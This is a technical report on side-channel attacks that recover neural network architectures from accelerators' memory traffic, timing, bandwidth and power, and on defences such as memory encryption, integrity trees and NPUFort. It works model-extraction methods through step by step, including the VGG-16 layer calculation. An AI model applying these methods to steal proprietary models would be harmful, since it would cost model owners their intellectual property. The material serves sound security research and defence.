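# Hardware Security Units and Application-Specific Memory Protection Against Side Channels That Reveal Neural Network Architecture

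## Neural network accelerators, memory encryption and side channels

Hardware security units and application-specific memory protection are circuits that protect a neural network while a specialised chip, called an accelerator or neural processing unit (NPU), runs it. The accelerator keeps most of its data in separate memory chips, and someone who can reach the wires between them can read or change whatever passes. A security unit encrypts the accelerator's instructions or data. Application-specific memory protection encrypts data and checks it for tampering, and it keeps the overhead low by exploiting the regular way neural networks use memory. Encryption alone does not hide which addresses the accelerator uses, how much data it moves, or when. An observer can often use a record of this activity, called a memory trace, to work out the network's architecture, meaning the number, types, sizes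 and connections of its layers. A leak through a device's behaviour rather than its output is called a side channel.

### One convolutional layer

A neural network passes data through a series of layers. Each layer takes in a block of numbers, combines it with weights (numbers learned in training) and writes out another block, called a feature map, which the next layer reads. In networks that process images, most operations happen in convolutional layers. *Efficient Scheduling Exploration for Secure DNN Accelerators* (Xuan, Fu and colleagues, 2026) puts their share at over 90 per cent in many popular networks.

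The input to a convolutional layer has a height H, a width W and a number of channels C; a colour photograph has three channels, for red, green and blue. A filter is a small block of weights with height R, width S and the same C channels. The layer slides the filter across the input, and at each position it multiplies every weight by the input value underneath and adds up the products to get one output number. One filter produces one output channel, so a layer with K filters produces a feature map with K channels, of some height P and width Q. Written out, with a stride t (how far the filter moves at each step) and a padding d (the rim of zeros around the input):

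output(k, p, q) = Σ over c, r, s of input(c, p·t − d + r, q·t − d + s) × weight(k, c, r, s)

Suppose a convolutional layer applies 128 filters of size 3 × 3 to a 56 × 56 input with 64 channels, using a stride of one and one pixel of zero padding on each side. The input has 200,704 values, the filters have 73,728 weights and the output has 401,408 values. The layer performs about 231 million multiplications. These counts depend only on the dimensions, so they stay the same when the weights or the input image change.

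### Tiles, buffers and the host processor

An accelerator works through a network layer by layer. As *MgX* (Hua, Umar and colleagues, 2020) describes, it fetches each layer's input feature map and weights from off-chip memory (DRAM), computes the output, and stores it back in DRAM for the next layer. It usually merges the smaller steps that follow a convolution, such as normalisation and pooling, into the same pass to avoid separate round trips to memory.

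DRAM is necessary because on-chip storage is small. Simulations modelled on Google's first Tensor Processing Unit (TPU-v1), a large accelerator, assume 24 megabytes of on-chip storage. That would easily hold the example layer but not the weights of a big network, and a chip in a camera may have much less. Software therefore cuts each layer into tiles, which are blocks small enough for the on-chip buffers, and chooses their shape so that the accelerator reuses each value as often as possible before discarding it. The accelerator loads an input tile and some filters, computes the matching piece of the output, writes it out and moves to the next tile. If the software also splits the channels, the accelerator may write unfinished totals, called partial sums, to DRAM and read them back several times.

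Input tiles overlap, so some addresses appear in the memory traffic more than once. With a 3 × 3 filter, for example, the accelerator needs a 10 × 10 patch of input to compute an 8 × 8 patch of output, and the input patch next to it shares two of those columns. Neighbouring layers may also divide the same feature map differently, with one writing it in long strips and the next reading it in squares.

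A host processor, normally an ordinary CPU, runs the large body of software that plans the schedule and sends the accelerator simple commands. Hua, Umar and colleagues (2020), in *GuardNN*, a design for a secure accelerator, note that TPU-v1 has only about a dozen instructions, five of them important. The accelerator itself makes few control decisions. CPUs rely on caches, which keep recently used data close by in a way that depends on the running program. Accelerators typically move large blocks of data explicitly instead, and Xuan and colleagues note that the order, size and reuse of every tile are fixed before execution begins.

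### Who can watch, and what they see

Designers of secure accelerators usually trust everything inside the chip and distrust the external memory, the bus and the host. Several kinds of attackers can operate outside the chip, and they do not all observe the same information.

On a CPU, a hostile operating system can revoke a program's access to its memory pages and record which page it tries to use next. This reveals the exact order of accesses, but locates each one only to within a 4-kilobyte page, and the constant interruptions are easy to detect. The host can learn more from an accelerator such as GuardNN, where it holds the graph of the network's layers and schedules every operation, so it does not need to infer the architecture from a trace. Hiding the architecture from the host would require hiding the accelerator's commands from it.

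An unprivileged program on the same machine must rely on resources it shares with the victim. In a classic cache attack, it fills part of a shared cache with its own data, waits, and times how long that data takes to read back. Slow reads mean that the victim has been using that part of the cache. The method resolves 64-byte blocks, but other programs add noise and the attacker misses some accesses. Recent work has found comparable leaks on hardware for neural networks. *PAGE404* (2026) reports that supposedly isolated partitions of the graphics processor (GPU) in NVIDIA's Grace Hopper, a platform that joins a CPU to a GPU, share a set of access counters. By watching these counters, a program in one partition could tell ten GPU routines apart with 94 per cent accuracy, provided that the routines used memory which the operating system had allocated. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing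 Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (2026) reports a timing leak between customers even on two physically separate GPUs, through the host memory they share. Attackers of this kind must guess from timings because they do not obtain a list of addresses.

An attacker with a probe on the memory bus can see which addresses are accessed. In *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2019) put an interposer, a small circuit board, between a memory module and its socket and copied the signals to an analyser. They saw addresses at 64-byte resolution without disturbing the victim. Their main difficulty was that a CPU's cache absorbs many accesses before they reach the bus. This is much less of a problem for someone attacking an accelerator that moves its tiles explicitly.

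The price of the equipment used to deter attackers. Lee, Jung and colleagues found analysers for rent at $6,500 a month and one for sale at $170,000. In *TEE.fail* (2026), Chuang, Seto and colleagues built an interposer for current DDR5 server memory for under $1,000, using second-hand parts and a soldering iron. The interposer monitors only one of the server's sixteen or more memory channels, so they also had to modify the operating system to map the addresses of interest to that channel.

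Some accelerators have their memory in the same package as the processor, which leaves no exposed connection between them to probe. Lee, Ashok and colleagues (2025) report in *Secure Machine Learning Hardware* that some designers of protected GPUs therefore treat such memory as trusted, but that many consumer GPUs and low-power accelerators still use DRAM in separate packages.

Power and electromagnetic side channels arise from currents inside the accelerator, and an attacker measures them with a power sensor or a nearby antenna instead of reading the memory bus. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2025) classes them separately from memory and timing leaks, and most memory protection designs, including GuardNN, exclude them. Lee, Ashok and colleagues list attacks that used such measurements to recover the number of layers and the size of each. Even perfectly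 disguised memory traffic would not stop these attacks, so the exclusion is a real limit.

### Trusted execution environments

Processor makers use a trusted execution environment (TEE) to defend against a hostile operating system and sometimes against physical probing. Sakurai (2026) describes a TEE in *TEE Anchor* as a region of main memory that the processor isolates from all other software, however privileged, and in many designs also encrypts. A companion mechanism, remote attestation, lets a distant user check that genuine hardware is running the expected program. The processor signs a description of its state with a key derived from a secret inside the chip, and the manufacturer vouches for that key.

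GuardNN gives each accelerator chip its own private key. The user sends encrypted weights and inputs, and no instruction lets the host extract them unencrypted. The off-chip memory also needs protection, because the accelerator must store this data there between layers.

### Memory encryption step by step

The usual cipher is the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which turns a 128-bit block into another 128-bit block under a secret key. Encrypting each block directly with AES on its way to memory has two drawbacks. Equal blocks produce equal ciphertext, so an observer can see repetition in the data. On every read, the chip must also wait for the block to arrive before it can start decrypting.

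Counter mode avoids both problems. The chip never feeds the data to AES. It encrypts a counter to obtain a mask, known as a pad, and combines mask and data by exclusive-or (⊕), an operation that undoes itself when repeated:

ciphertext = plaintext ⊕ AES(key, address ‖ version number)

plaintext = ciphertext ⊕ AES(key, address ‖ version number)

The sign ‖ joins two strings of bits end to end. The address makes the mask differ between memory locations, and the version number makes it differ between writes to the same location. On a write, the chip increases the version number by one, computes the mask, applies it to the data and sends the result to memory. On a read, it looks up the version number and computes the mask while waiting for the data, which hides most of the delay.

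The encryption is secure only if no mask is used twice. If two pieces of data share a mask, an observer can combine the two ciphertexts to cancel it and get the exclusive-or of the two plaintexts. Version numbers therefore have to be long enough not to run out and repeat. The memory encryption engine in Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), a TEE that first appeared in 2015, gives each 64-byte block a 56-bit version number. Gueron (2016), in *A Memory Encryption Engine Suitable for General Purpose Processors*, calculated that exhausting one would take at least eight years of continuous writing. The version numbers do not fit on the chip, so they too are stored in DRAM, which adds 11 per cent to storage and traffic according to MgX.

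Encryption does not stop an attacker from altering the ciphertext, so the chip also computes a message authentication code (MAC), a short checksum of the ciphertext, its address and its version number, using a secret key. It stores the MAC with the data, then recomputes it on every read and compares the two. The comparison fails if someone has changed the block or copied it from another address. In SGX, a single failure locks the memory until the machine restarts with new keys, and Gueron estimated that guessing a valid 56-bit MAC would take about two million years on average. The chip can verify only whole blocks, and tiles may not line up with them. In an example from Xuan and colleagues, a 5 × 5 tile straddles four protected blocks, so the chip needs all four to verify it.

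An attacker can still record a block together with its MAC and version number and restore all three later. The three match, so the chip accepts the stale data. The defence against this replay attack is a hash tree, also called a Merkle tree, whose root stays inside the chip.

Gueron's small example has four data blocks. Each has a version number and a MAC that covers both the block and that number. Another MAC covers the four version numbers and a counter that never leaves the chip. Every write increases the block's version number and the on-chip counter, and the chip recomputes the MACs. If an attacker later restores an old block with its old version number and MAC, the block passes its own check, but the version number no longer matches the MAC over the group. Restoring the old group MAC also fails, because it was computed with an earlier value of the on-chip counter. The tree only needs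 to cover the version numbers, since each block's MAC already ties the data to its version number. *Streamlining Integrity Tree Updates for Secure Persistent Non-Volatile Memory* (2020) credits this smaller tree to Rogers and colleagues, whose design replaced trees over the entire memory.

Adding levels to the tree lets a small amount of on-chip storage protect a much larger memory, but it can also increase memory traffic. In SGX, 4 kilobytes on the chip guarded 96 megabytes of data. To read one block with nothing cached, the engine fetched six blocks from DRAM: the data, the MAC, the version number and three levels of the tree. An accelerator with a fixed schedule can often compute its version numbers on the chip, which removes the need for a tree. The application-specific schemes build on this approach.

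### What current server processors leave out

Academic accelerator designs generally rely on counter mode and replay protection, but current server processors have dropped both. They use AES-XTS, which varies the encryption only by address, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. The change let protected memory grow from 512 megabytes to a terabyte. Intel (2026) rates the resulting protection as giving only partial confidentiality against physical attacks and no protection against replay. Chuang and colleagues exploited the repeated ciphertexts by building a dictionary of them, matching it against bus traffic and extracting the keys Intel processors use to attest that they are genuine.

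Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) places physical interposers out of scope, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that AMD will not release a mitigation, for the same reason. Sakurai considers waiting for a hardware fix unrealistic as of 2026. An affected server gives an attached secure accelerator little protection if the attacker can open the case.

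### Addresses, volumes and times remain visible

Even the older and stronger SGX engine does not hide the pattern of memory traffic. Gueron stated that it was not designed to stop someone who tracks the memory over time from learning when the processor writes and to which addresses. A DRAM module needs an address to find data, and standard modules have no circuitry to decrypt one, so the processor must send addresses unencrypted. Lee, Jung and colleagues used the addresses alone to recover most of the sensitive data in a spell-checker and a database cache running on CPUs, even though SGX had encrypted the memory of both throughout.

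The size and timing of encrypted memory accesses reveal an unusual amount about a neural network. Counter-mode encryption preserves data length, so an encrypted feature map takes up as much memory as an unencrypted one, and anyone monitoring the memory bus can see when the accelerator writes it and reads it back. An attacker can often recover the layer sizes from this information.

Hua and colleagues use the same regularity to argue that their accelerator, GuardNN, is safe from memory and timing side channels. Its addresses and timings do not vary with the inputs or the weights, as long as the chip does not skip work depending on the values it processes, so a trace reveals nothing about either. The argument is sound for those two secrets. Hua and colleagues do not extend it to the network's structure, which determines the trace, because they treat the structure as public.

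## How memory traffic and timing reveal a network's architecture

The founding demonstration of this leak was *Reverse Engineering Convolutional Neural Networks through Side-Channel Information Leaks* (2018), which appeared two years before GuardNN and has the same lead author. Hua, Zhang and Suh attacked two image classifiers on an accelerator that encrypted its off-chip data. They used addresses and timings to narrow AlexNet, a well-known 2012 network, to 24 possible architectures. They narrowed SqueezeNet, which reaches similar accuracy with about a fiftieth of the weights, to nine by assuming that its repeated building blocks are all alike.

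Hua, Zhang and Suh assume an attacker who has the device in hand, can run the network on chosen inputs and sees its outputs. The attacker also sees the address and time of every off-chip memory access, and whether it is a read or a write, but cannot see inside the chip. According to *CSI Neural Network* (2018), they collected their memory trace through a hardware Trojan, a spying circuit they had installed themselves. Their result therefore shows what a complete trace contains, but not how hard it is to obtain one with a probe.

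### From accesses to layer sizes

The attacker first divides the trace into layers. The first read from a freshly written address shows that one layer has finished and another has begun. Partial sums complicate this because the accelerator writes them and reads them back within the same layer. The attacker can distinguish the two cases because the accelerator normally overwrites partial sums with new totals after reading them, but leaves a finished feature map unchanged until later layers have used it.

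The same reads show how the layers connect. Some networks have bypass paths, which carry a feature map past several layers and add it back in later. In the trace, a bypass appears as a read from a feature map that the accelerator wrote several layers earlier. Hua, Zhang and Suh used such reads to find the bypasses in SqueezeNet.

Within a layer, the attacker sorts the addresses by how the accelerator uses them. The accelerator only reads the weights, because they do not change while the network is running. It writes the output feature map, and it reads the input feature map from addresses that the previous layer wrote to. The first layer's input is the image, which the attacker supplied. The attacker then counts the addresses in each group to get the sizes of the weights and feature maps, as Liu, Dachman-Soled and Srivastava explain in *Mitigating Reverse Engineering Attacks on Deep Neural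 Networks*. The count must include each address only once, even if the accelerator accesses it repeatedly.

These sizes constrain the layer's dimensions. For a square input of width W with C channels, K square filters of width R, and a square output of width P:

input values = W² × C

weights = R² × C × K

output values = P² × K

P = (W + 2d − R) / t + 1, rounded down

As before, t is the stride and d is the padding on each side. If a pooling step follows the convolution, the accelerator usually shrinks the feature map before writing it to memory. The attacker then sees only the smaller map and must also work out the pooling window and its stride. Designers rarely choose a stride larger than the filter, which would skip parts of the input, or padding so wide that a filter could land entirely on zeros. Because the values must also be whole numbers, the attacker can list every combination that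 fits.

Repeated reads can shorten the list of candidate architectures. Neighbouring input tiles overlap by R − t columns, where R is the filter width and t is the stride. If the accelerator fetches the shared columns twice, the attacker can measure the overlap and learn R − t. An accelerator that keeps those columns on the chip doesn't reveal the overlap this way. *Revealing CNN Architectures via Side-Channel Analysis in Dataflow-based Inference Accelerators* (2023) describes an attack that exploits patterns of data reuse. Some accelerators keep the weights in place and stream the other data past them, while others keep the unfinished outputs in place, and each design produces a different pattern in the trace. The attack fully recovered the architectures of well-known convolutional networks on both kinds of accelerator.

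A convolution needs P² × R² × C × K multiplications, with P measured before any pooling. The time between two layer boundaries rises with this number, so the attacker can also rule out candidates that would have taken much more or much less time than the layer did.

### A worked example: the first layer of VGG-16

VGG-16 is an image classifier with 13 convolutional layers and three fully connected ones, in which every output depends on every input. Suppose that the attacker feeds it a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels and counts each value in the first layer's traffic once. The counts are 150,528 input values, 1,728 weights and 3,211,264 output values. (Leave aside the 64 biases, constants that the layer adds to its outputs.)

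The attacker already knows that the input has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values, so comparing this number with the input count shows how many bytes the accelerator uses per value. A probe that resolves only 64-byte blocks would lose no precision here, because at one byte per value the three groups fill exactly 2,352, 27 and 50,176 blocks.

Dividing the 1,728 weights by the three input channels gives R² × K = 576, where R is the filter width and K is the number of filters. Eight values of R have squares that divide 576 evenly, and each determines K. The output width P then follows from P² = 3,211,264 / K.

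| Filter width R | Number of filters K | Output width P | Possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 576 | 74.67 | No, not a whole number |
| 2 | 144 | 149.33 | No, not a whole number |
| 3 | 64 | 224 | Yes |
| 4 | 36 | 298.67 | No, not a whole number |
| 6 | 16 | 448 | No, wider than the input |
| 8 | 9 | 597.33 | No, not a whole number |
| 12 | 4 | 896 | No, wider than the input |
| 24 | 1 | 1,792 | No, wider than the input |

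In ordinary networks, the padding on both sides together is narrower than the filter, so the output cannot be wider than the input. This leaves only one possibility, 64 filters of width 3. The output is exactly as wide as the input, so the stride must be one and the padding one pixel on each side. The attacker has now worked out the layer's whole architecture without using the timing.

This depends on knowing how people usually design networks. If filters did not have to be square, the counts would still imply K = 64, but a 1 × 9 filter would fit as well as a 3 × 3 one. *NeuroPlug* (2024) treats such regularities as information available to the attacker. Layer sizes are mostly multiples of squares, and the attacker can base further guesses on related networks.

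### Why several candidates usually remain

The 64 filters of the first layer become the 64 input channels of the second, so the attacker can work through the network in order. But some layers have more than one solution. AlexNet's second convolutional layer takes a 27 × 27 input with 96 channels and applies 256 filters of width 5, which have 614,400 weights in total. Pooling then shrinks the output to 13 × 13, or 43,264 values across all channels. For the same input, a layer with 64 filters of width 10 and no pooling has the same number of weights, and its 26 × 26 output has the same number of values.

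Timing does not help much to distinguish the real layer from the alternative, because the real layer needs about 448 million multiplications and the alternative about 415 million, a difference of 8 per cent. Repeated reads could distinguish them if the accelerator fetched overlapping columns twice, because the overlap would be four columns for the real layer and nine for the alternative. Hua, Zhang and Suh included both versions in their list, and the choice affects later layers because the third layer receives either 256 channels or 64.

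Once trained, the 24 AlexNet candidates ranged in classification accuracy from 46.5 to 58.8 per cent. An attacker who picked one at random could end up as much as 12.3 percentage points below the best, but one able to train all 24 can keep the most accurate. Short training runs may be enough for a first selection. With SqueezeNet, three passes through the training data clearly separated the candidates, whereas the network's original training took about 70.

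A deeper network does not necessarily leave many more candidate architectures. SqueezeNet has eight similar building blocks, and if each could have different dimensions, 329 combinations would fit the trace. Assuming that the blocks share one design reduces the number to nine. Liu and colleagues simulated four small networks with four to eight layers and found four, six, one and eight candidates. The network with only one candidate, the exact solution, had seven layers. Their simulated memory was more orderly than real memory, with one address for each value and all the feature maps stored in order.

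Attacks through a CPU's cache have had similar success without a list of addresses. Mohammadi and colleagues describe Cache Telepathy, in which a program running beside the victim detects calls to matrix multiplication routines. By counting the calls, it works out the matrix dimensions and from them the layers. The attack reduced the search space for VGG-16 from 5.4 × 10¹² architectures to 16, and for ResNet-50, a deeper network with bypasses, from 6 × 10⁴⁶ to 512. The starting figures depend on how many options the researchers allow for each layer, so the number of remaining candidates is a better measure of the leak than the size of the reduction.

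### Reading a GPU's traffic like speech

A graphics processor produces a much messier trace than a simple accelerator. It runs each layer as one or more small programs called kernels, and a single convolution may need over ten of them. Nvidia's library chooses at run time among seven ways of computing a convolution. Caches also hide part of the traffic. An attacker who sees hundreds of kernels may not know how many layers they belong to.

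Hu, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Network Model Extraction Attacks in Edge Devices by Hearing Architectural Hints*, treated identifying a network's layers as a speech recognition problem. Their attack, now known as DeepSniffer, describes each kernel by six numbers, including its running time, the volumes it reads and writes, and how far back in the sequence it finds the data it depends on. When kernels were classified one at a time, about 30 per cent got the wrong label. But some layers are much more likely than others to follow a given layer, just as some words are more likely to follow a given word. Hu and colleagues therefore used a recurrent network, which carries information along a sequence, and a decoder that searches for the most probable whole series of layers.

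They trained it on traffic from 8,500 randomly generated networks and tested it on real designs running on an Nvidia K40 GPU. They measured error as the number of layers one would have to insert, delete or replace to correct the predicted sequence, divided by the length of the true sequence. The error was 0.020 for VGG-16, 0.040 for ResNet-34 and 0.132 for a large version of NASNet, which has a far more complex layout. Context mattered most for complicated networks. The error of a classifier that ignored context rose from 0.18 on simple chains of layers to 0.5 on networks with branches and bypasses, while the error of the sequence model rose only from 0.065 to 0.104.

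The rest of the attack resembles the work on accelerators. When a layer reads data that an earlier layer wrote, the two are connected. The cache hides some reads from the bus, so Hu and colleagues first estimated the sizes of the layers that replace negative values with zero. More than 98 per cent of those layers' reads miss the cache and therefore appear on the bus. These sizes determine those of the neighbouring layers, and the dimension equations constrain the remaining dimensions. For ResNet-18, the predicted sequence omitted one normalisation step and included one extra layer, but neither error affects feature map sizes. Several sets of dimensions still fitted, so the attack identified a family of closely related architectures rather than a single one.

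Hu and colleagues took the memory traffic volumes and timings for each kernel from Nvidia's own profiling tool, not from a probe on the GPU's memory. An attacker using a real probe would have to recover the same quantities from raw signals. The method tolerates some measurement error. Adding 30 per cent random noise to the read and write volumes raised the error on their validation networks from 0.08 to 0.16.

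### Timing and bandwidth without addresses

Hiding the addresses removes most of these clues, but it does not hide how long the computation takes. In *Stealing Neural Networks via Timing Side Channels*, Duddu, Samanta and colleagues (2018) tried using only the total time a network takes to answer. Layers run one after another, so a deeper network tends to be slower. The researchers timed 100 networks of known depth on an Intel server CPU and fitted a statistical model to predict depth from time.

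For three small VGG-style networks with 9, 11 and 13 layers, Duddu and colleagues' best model predicted 8.8, 10.15 and 12.8 layers. They counted all three predictions as correct because they rounded up, but ordinary rounding would have made the second one 10. The model's mean squared error of 3.77 corresponds to a typical error of nearly two layers. Wide layers also take longer to run, which partly explains the error. In their measurements, a 16-layer VGG variant took 0.86 seconds, while a 19-layer variant took 0.55.

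Knowing the approximate depth still makes it easier to search for a substitute network. Duddu and colleagues used a program to propose networks of the estimated depth, then trained them to imitate the target. The best substitutes came within five percentage points of the target's accuracy, but their layers had different dimensions. The result is therefore evidence that an attacker can build a network with similar accuracy, but very little evidence that total running time reveals an architecture. The attacker also needs the same model of processor as the target's and has to repeat the timings for each input image size.

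An attacker who can follow the traffic over time learns much more. Banerjee, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Bandwidth Utilization Side-Channel on ML Inference Accelerators*, assumed that the system encrypts both data and addresses, a stronger protection than standard memory modules allow. The attacker sees only how many bytes cross the memory interface from moment to moment. That is enough to reveal layers, because the software picks the best tile size for each layer's dimensions. In VGG-16, the rate at which the accelerator loads weights changes from layer to layer, and the bursts within a layer show how many tiles it has.

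Banerjee and colleagues tested this on VTA, an openly available accelerator design, running at 100 megahertz on a reprogrammable chip. They added a counter for the bytes read and sampled it 250,000 times a second, or once every 400 clock cycles. They first used these readings to look for the boundaries between layers in six image classifiers. In AlexNet, VGG-11 and VGG-16, every boundary they flagged was real. In ResNet-50, which has many short layers and many identical adjacent ones, only a third of the flagged boundaries were real. They reported detecting 73.9 per cent of boundaries across the six networks.

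A second classifier identified the type of layer between two boundaries with 95.3 per cent accuracy, but Banerjee and colleagues gave it the true boundaries, so this figure does not measure the accuracy of the complete attack. They also assumed that the attacker had already recorded the bandwidth pattern of every possible layer and that the victim used the fastest tile sizes. The counter stood in for a hostile hypervisor, the software that divides a cloud server among its customers. An ordinary customer could in principle estimate the same rates from slowdowns in its own memory accesses, though the experiment did not test this. Even so, encrypting the addresses is not enough to hide the architecture, because a defence must also deal with the amount and timing of traffic.

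### Transformers and commercial chips

The early attacks targeted convolutional networks, but most commercial interest has since moved to transformers, the design behind large language models. A transformer's dimensions are easier to recover from a memory trace because it is a stack of blocks that usually have the same dimensions. The most important of these is the hidden dimension, which is how many numbers represent each token (a word or part of one). In a common design, each block has some square weight matrices whose sides equal the hidden dimension, so an attacker who counts 16,777,216 weights in one of them can take the square root to get a hidden dimension of 4,096. The attacker can also count the blocks to find the network's depth.

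Getting the trace is the harder part, because a probe cannot reach memory inside the GPU's package. *OTRO* (2026) describes the usual protected setup in data centres, which keeps weights and intermediate results in that memory and encrypts and authenticates traffic to the CPU. Recent attacks on such hardware rely on what other customers or ordinary programs can still observe.

Several of these attacks recognise a network from a list prepared in advance. *NVBleed* (2025) reports an attack on NVLink, the connection between Nvidia GPUs, that identifies which of ten familiar networks is running by measuring how busy the link is. An attacker can also use the counters that *PAGE404* found shared between GPU partitions to identify language models and measure the lengths of their inputs and outputs. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) cites another attack, GhostAccess,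 which identified workloads across customers with over 99 per cent accuracy from GPU writes that reach the CPU's cache. Such attacks, however accurate, solve an easier problem than the one Hua, Zhang and Suh studied, and they reveal little about a design that is not on the list. But if a company has built its product on a published model, recognising that model may be all an attacker needs.

*Energon* (2025) comes closer to extraction. It trains convolutional networks to predict a transformer's architectural details from the power and temperature readings that Nvidia's management software offers to ordinary users. The attack identified the correct model family for 95 per cent of language models and 91.25 per cent of vision models, and predicted the details of unfamiliar models with over 89 per cent accuracy while other programs were running. In response, Nvidia recommended switching off these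 readings on GPUs shared by several customers and in confidential computing deployments. This removes one source of information but does not hide memory traffic.

A customer can even estimate a language model's size over the internet. Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, sent long prompts and timed the first token of the reply. For long prompts, most of the work lies in attention, the step that compares every token with every other, so the time grows roughly as

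time ≈ α + β × L × ℓ² × D

where L is the number of layers, ℓ the length of the prompt and D the hidden dimension. They fitted the constants α and β on open models, estimated D separately from the probabilities that the service reports for its output tokens, and solved for L.

This approach refines Duddu and colleagues' idea with a better account of where the time goes, but it has the same weakness. Even when Ellis and colleagues supplied the correct hidden dimension, the estimated depth was off by about 50 per cent on average for models with at least three billion parameters. For a 32-layer model, an error of that size gives an estimate of 16 or 48 layers, which spans the whole range of depths they tested. The error was much lower for some models, such as Qwen2.5-7B at about 16 per cent, but it often exceeded 100 per cent for models with fewer than three billion parameters. *CloakLM* (2026)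 similarly rates attacks that time congestion on shared links as good for coarse properties only.

The older results apply best to cameras, cars and other devices whose accelerators use separate DRAM chips and follow a fixed schedule. They also assume that the size of a stored feature map matches its dimensions, which is not true of accelerators that compress away zeros. A later attack, HuffDuff, addresses that case. Attackers have succeeded against small commercial accelerators through other channels. *No TPU Left Behind* (2025), a proposal for protecting Google's Edge TPU, cites TPUXtract, an attack by Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025) that extracts a network's layer settings from the chip's electromagnetic emissions. Moving the weights into the processor does not remove the access pattern. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) describes earlier work on chips that compute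 inside their memory cells, where the fixed order of accesses to the weights still revealed the types of layers and the architecture.

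## Encrypting instructions and data in a dedicated security unit

An attacker who can read an accelerator's unencrypted instructions can learn the network's architecture directly, without having to infer it. A convolution command, for example, must specify the sizes of the input and filters, the stride and the location of the data. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2019) designed *NPUFort* to address this weakness by adding a security unit to the accelerator. They argued that the interrupt status register and side channels leak more of the structure, so the hardware should encrypt the instructions and sensitive data and obscure what remains visible.

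An interrupt is a signal that a device sends to make the processor handle an event. Accelerators commonly send one at the end of each layer so that the host can issue the next, and a status register records the interrupt. Software that can repeatedly read this register can count the layers and time each one without a probe on the memory bus. Encrypting the weights does not prevent this, because the host still needs the signal to issue the next layer. Changing the form of the signal does not help much either if it still arrives when the layer ends.

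### The path of an instruction and a weight

NPUFort has one AES module for instructions and another for data. According to *SparseLock* (Shrivastava and Sarangi, 2023), which presents a later protection scheme, the data module encrypts only the features that matter most for security. NPUFort also has no integrity check, so the chip cannot detect altered ciphertext.

*Seculator* (2022) describes how a later accelerator, which also protects its instructions, processes a layer. The weights and the user's input start out encrypted in memory. The host sends the accelerator the layer's instructions, protected with a shared key, and tells it where to find the encrypted data. The accelerator loads the data onto the chip, performs the convolution, writes the encrypted result back to memory and notifies the host. If its security module detects a breach, the system reboots.

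The shared key protects the instructions from someone probing the link, but the host also holds the key, so the program that issues the instructions needs its own protection if the host's operating system is hostile. Shrivastava and Sarangi place that program in a trusted execution environment on the CPU, and its safety then depends on that environment. GuardNN avoids the problem by treating the architecture as public, so Hua and colleagues could leave the accelerator's base instructions unchanged.

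In Seculator, the host sends a batch of encrypted instructions for each layer and gets a notice when the layer is finished, so an observer of the link can count the layers without decrypting anything. An accelerator can reduce this leak by relying less on the host. In the system that Shrivastava and Sarangi assume for SparseLock, the CPU sends a few instructions at the start and the accelerator then runs on its own.

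Instruction encryption is most useful against an attacker who can read the memory's contents but cannot observe how it is accessed. Lee, Ashok and colleagues describe cold-boot attacks, in which someone removes a DRAM module soon after the power goes off and reads it in another machine before the data fade. A single snapshot does not record the order or timing of accesses, but the attacker can still get the architecture from any unencrypted instructions in it. Encrypting the instructions prevents the attacker from reading the architecture directly from the snapshot.

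### Does the added delay hide the layers?

According to Shrivastava and Sarangi, Wang and colleagues also claimed that the extra time spent on encryption obscures the side-channel signatures an attacker looks for. Whether it does depends on how the delay varies.

Suppose that layer i takes a time Tᵢ without encryption, and that the security unit adds the same delay d to every layer. Then:

observed time of layer i = Tᵢ + d

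difference between layers i and j = (Tᵢ + d) − (Tⱼ + d) = Tᵢ − Tⱼ

If two layers take 300 and 500 microseconds and the delay adds 10 to each, the observer measures 310 and 510. The second layer still takes 200 microseconds longer than the first. An attacker who can run a known network on the same model of chip can measure the delay and subtract it.

When the encryption hardware is slower than the memory, the delay may instead grow with the amount of data, which depends on the layer's dimensions. *SEALing Neural Network Models in Secure Deep Learning Accelerators* (Zuo, Hua and colleagues, 2020) assumes an AES engine that processes 8 gigabytes a second. The example layer from the start of this report has a 56 × 56 input and 128 filters. At one byte per value, moving each value once would send 675,840 bytes through the engine, which takes about 84 microseconds. With 256 filters, the same layer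 would need 1,150,976 bytes and about 144 microseconds. An attacker can therefore use the running time to estimate the layer's size.

A random delay would be harder to remove from a single run, although an attacker who can repeat the run may be able to average it away.

Accelerators have an advantage over ordinary processors because, as Lee, Ashok and colleagues point out, they can perform steps such as setting negative values to zero in dedicated circuits that always take the same number of cycles. Timing therefore reveals little about individual values, only coarse patterns such as the total number of cycles in a layer. This helps protect the weights and inputs, but each layer's total is the information an attacker wants for inferring the architecture.

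### The addresses are still there

Encrypting the instructions and data does not change the block counts in the worked example of VGG-16's first layer, because the memory addresses must remain readable. The attacker's calculation did not use instructions or weight values, and Hua, Zhang and Suh had assumed from the start that the data was encrypted.

In their comparison of defences, Shrivastava and Sarangi rate NPUFort's security and encryption as partial, and rate it as offering no protection against attacks that steal an architecture. A similar comparison in *NeuroPlug*, another of their papers, lists the memory access pattern as NPUFort's remaining leak. It rates NPUFort as partly hiding time, but not hiding how often the accelerator reads the same data, how much other traffic separates a write from the next read of that data, or the total volume. Even the partial rating for time seems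 too high if the delay is constant.

Both verdicts come from the same two researchers, in papers proposing rival schemes, so neither independently confirms the other. But the main criticism does not depend on their authority, because an attacker can recover the layer sizes from addresses that NPUFort leaves readable.

Encrypting stored data was unlikely to be enough, because it leaves side channels open. The survey *Security of Neural Networks from Hardware Perspective* (Xu, Arafin and Qu, 2021) sorted side-channel attacks on neural networks into five groups: those using caches, memory access patterns, electromagnetic or power measurements, timing, and GPU behaviour. Researchers had recovered information about architectures with all five, but had recovered weights only with memory access patterns and electromagnetic or power measurements. The architecture is therefore easier to recover through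 a side channel than the weights are.

### SEAL and the cost of encrypting everything

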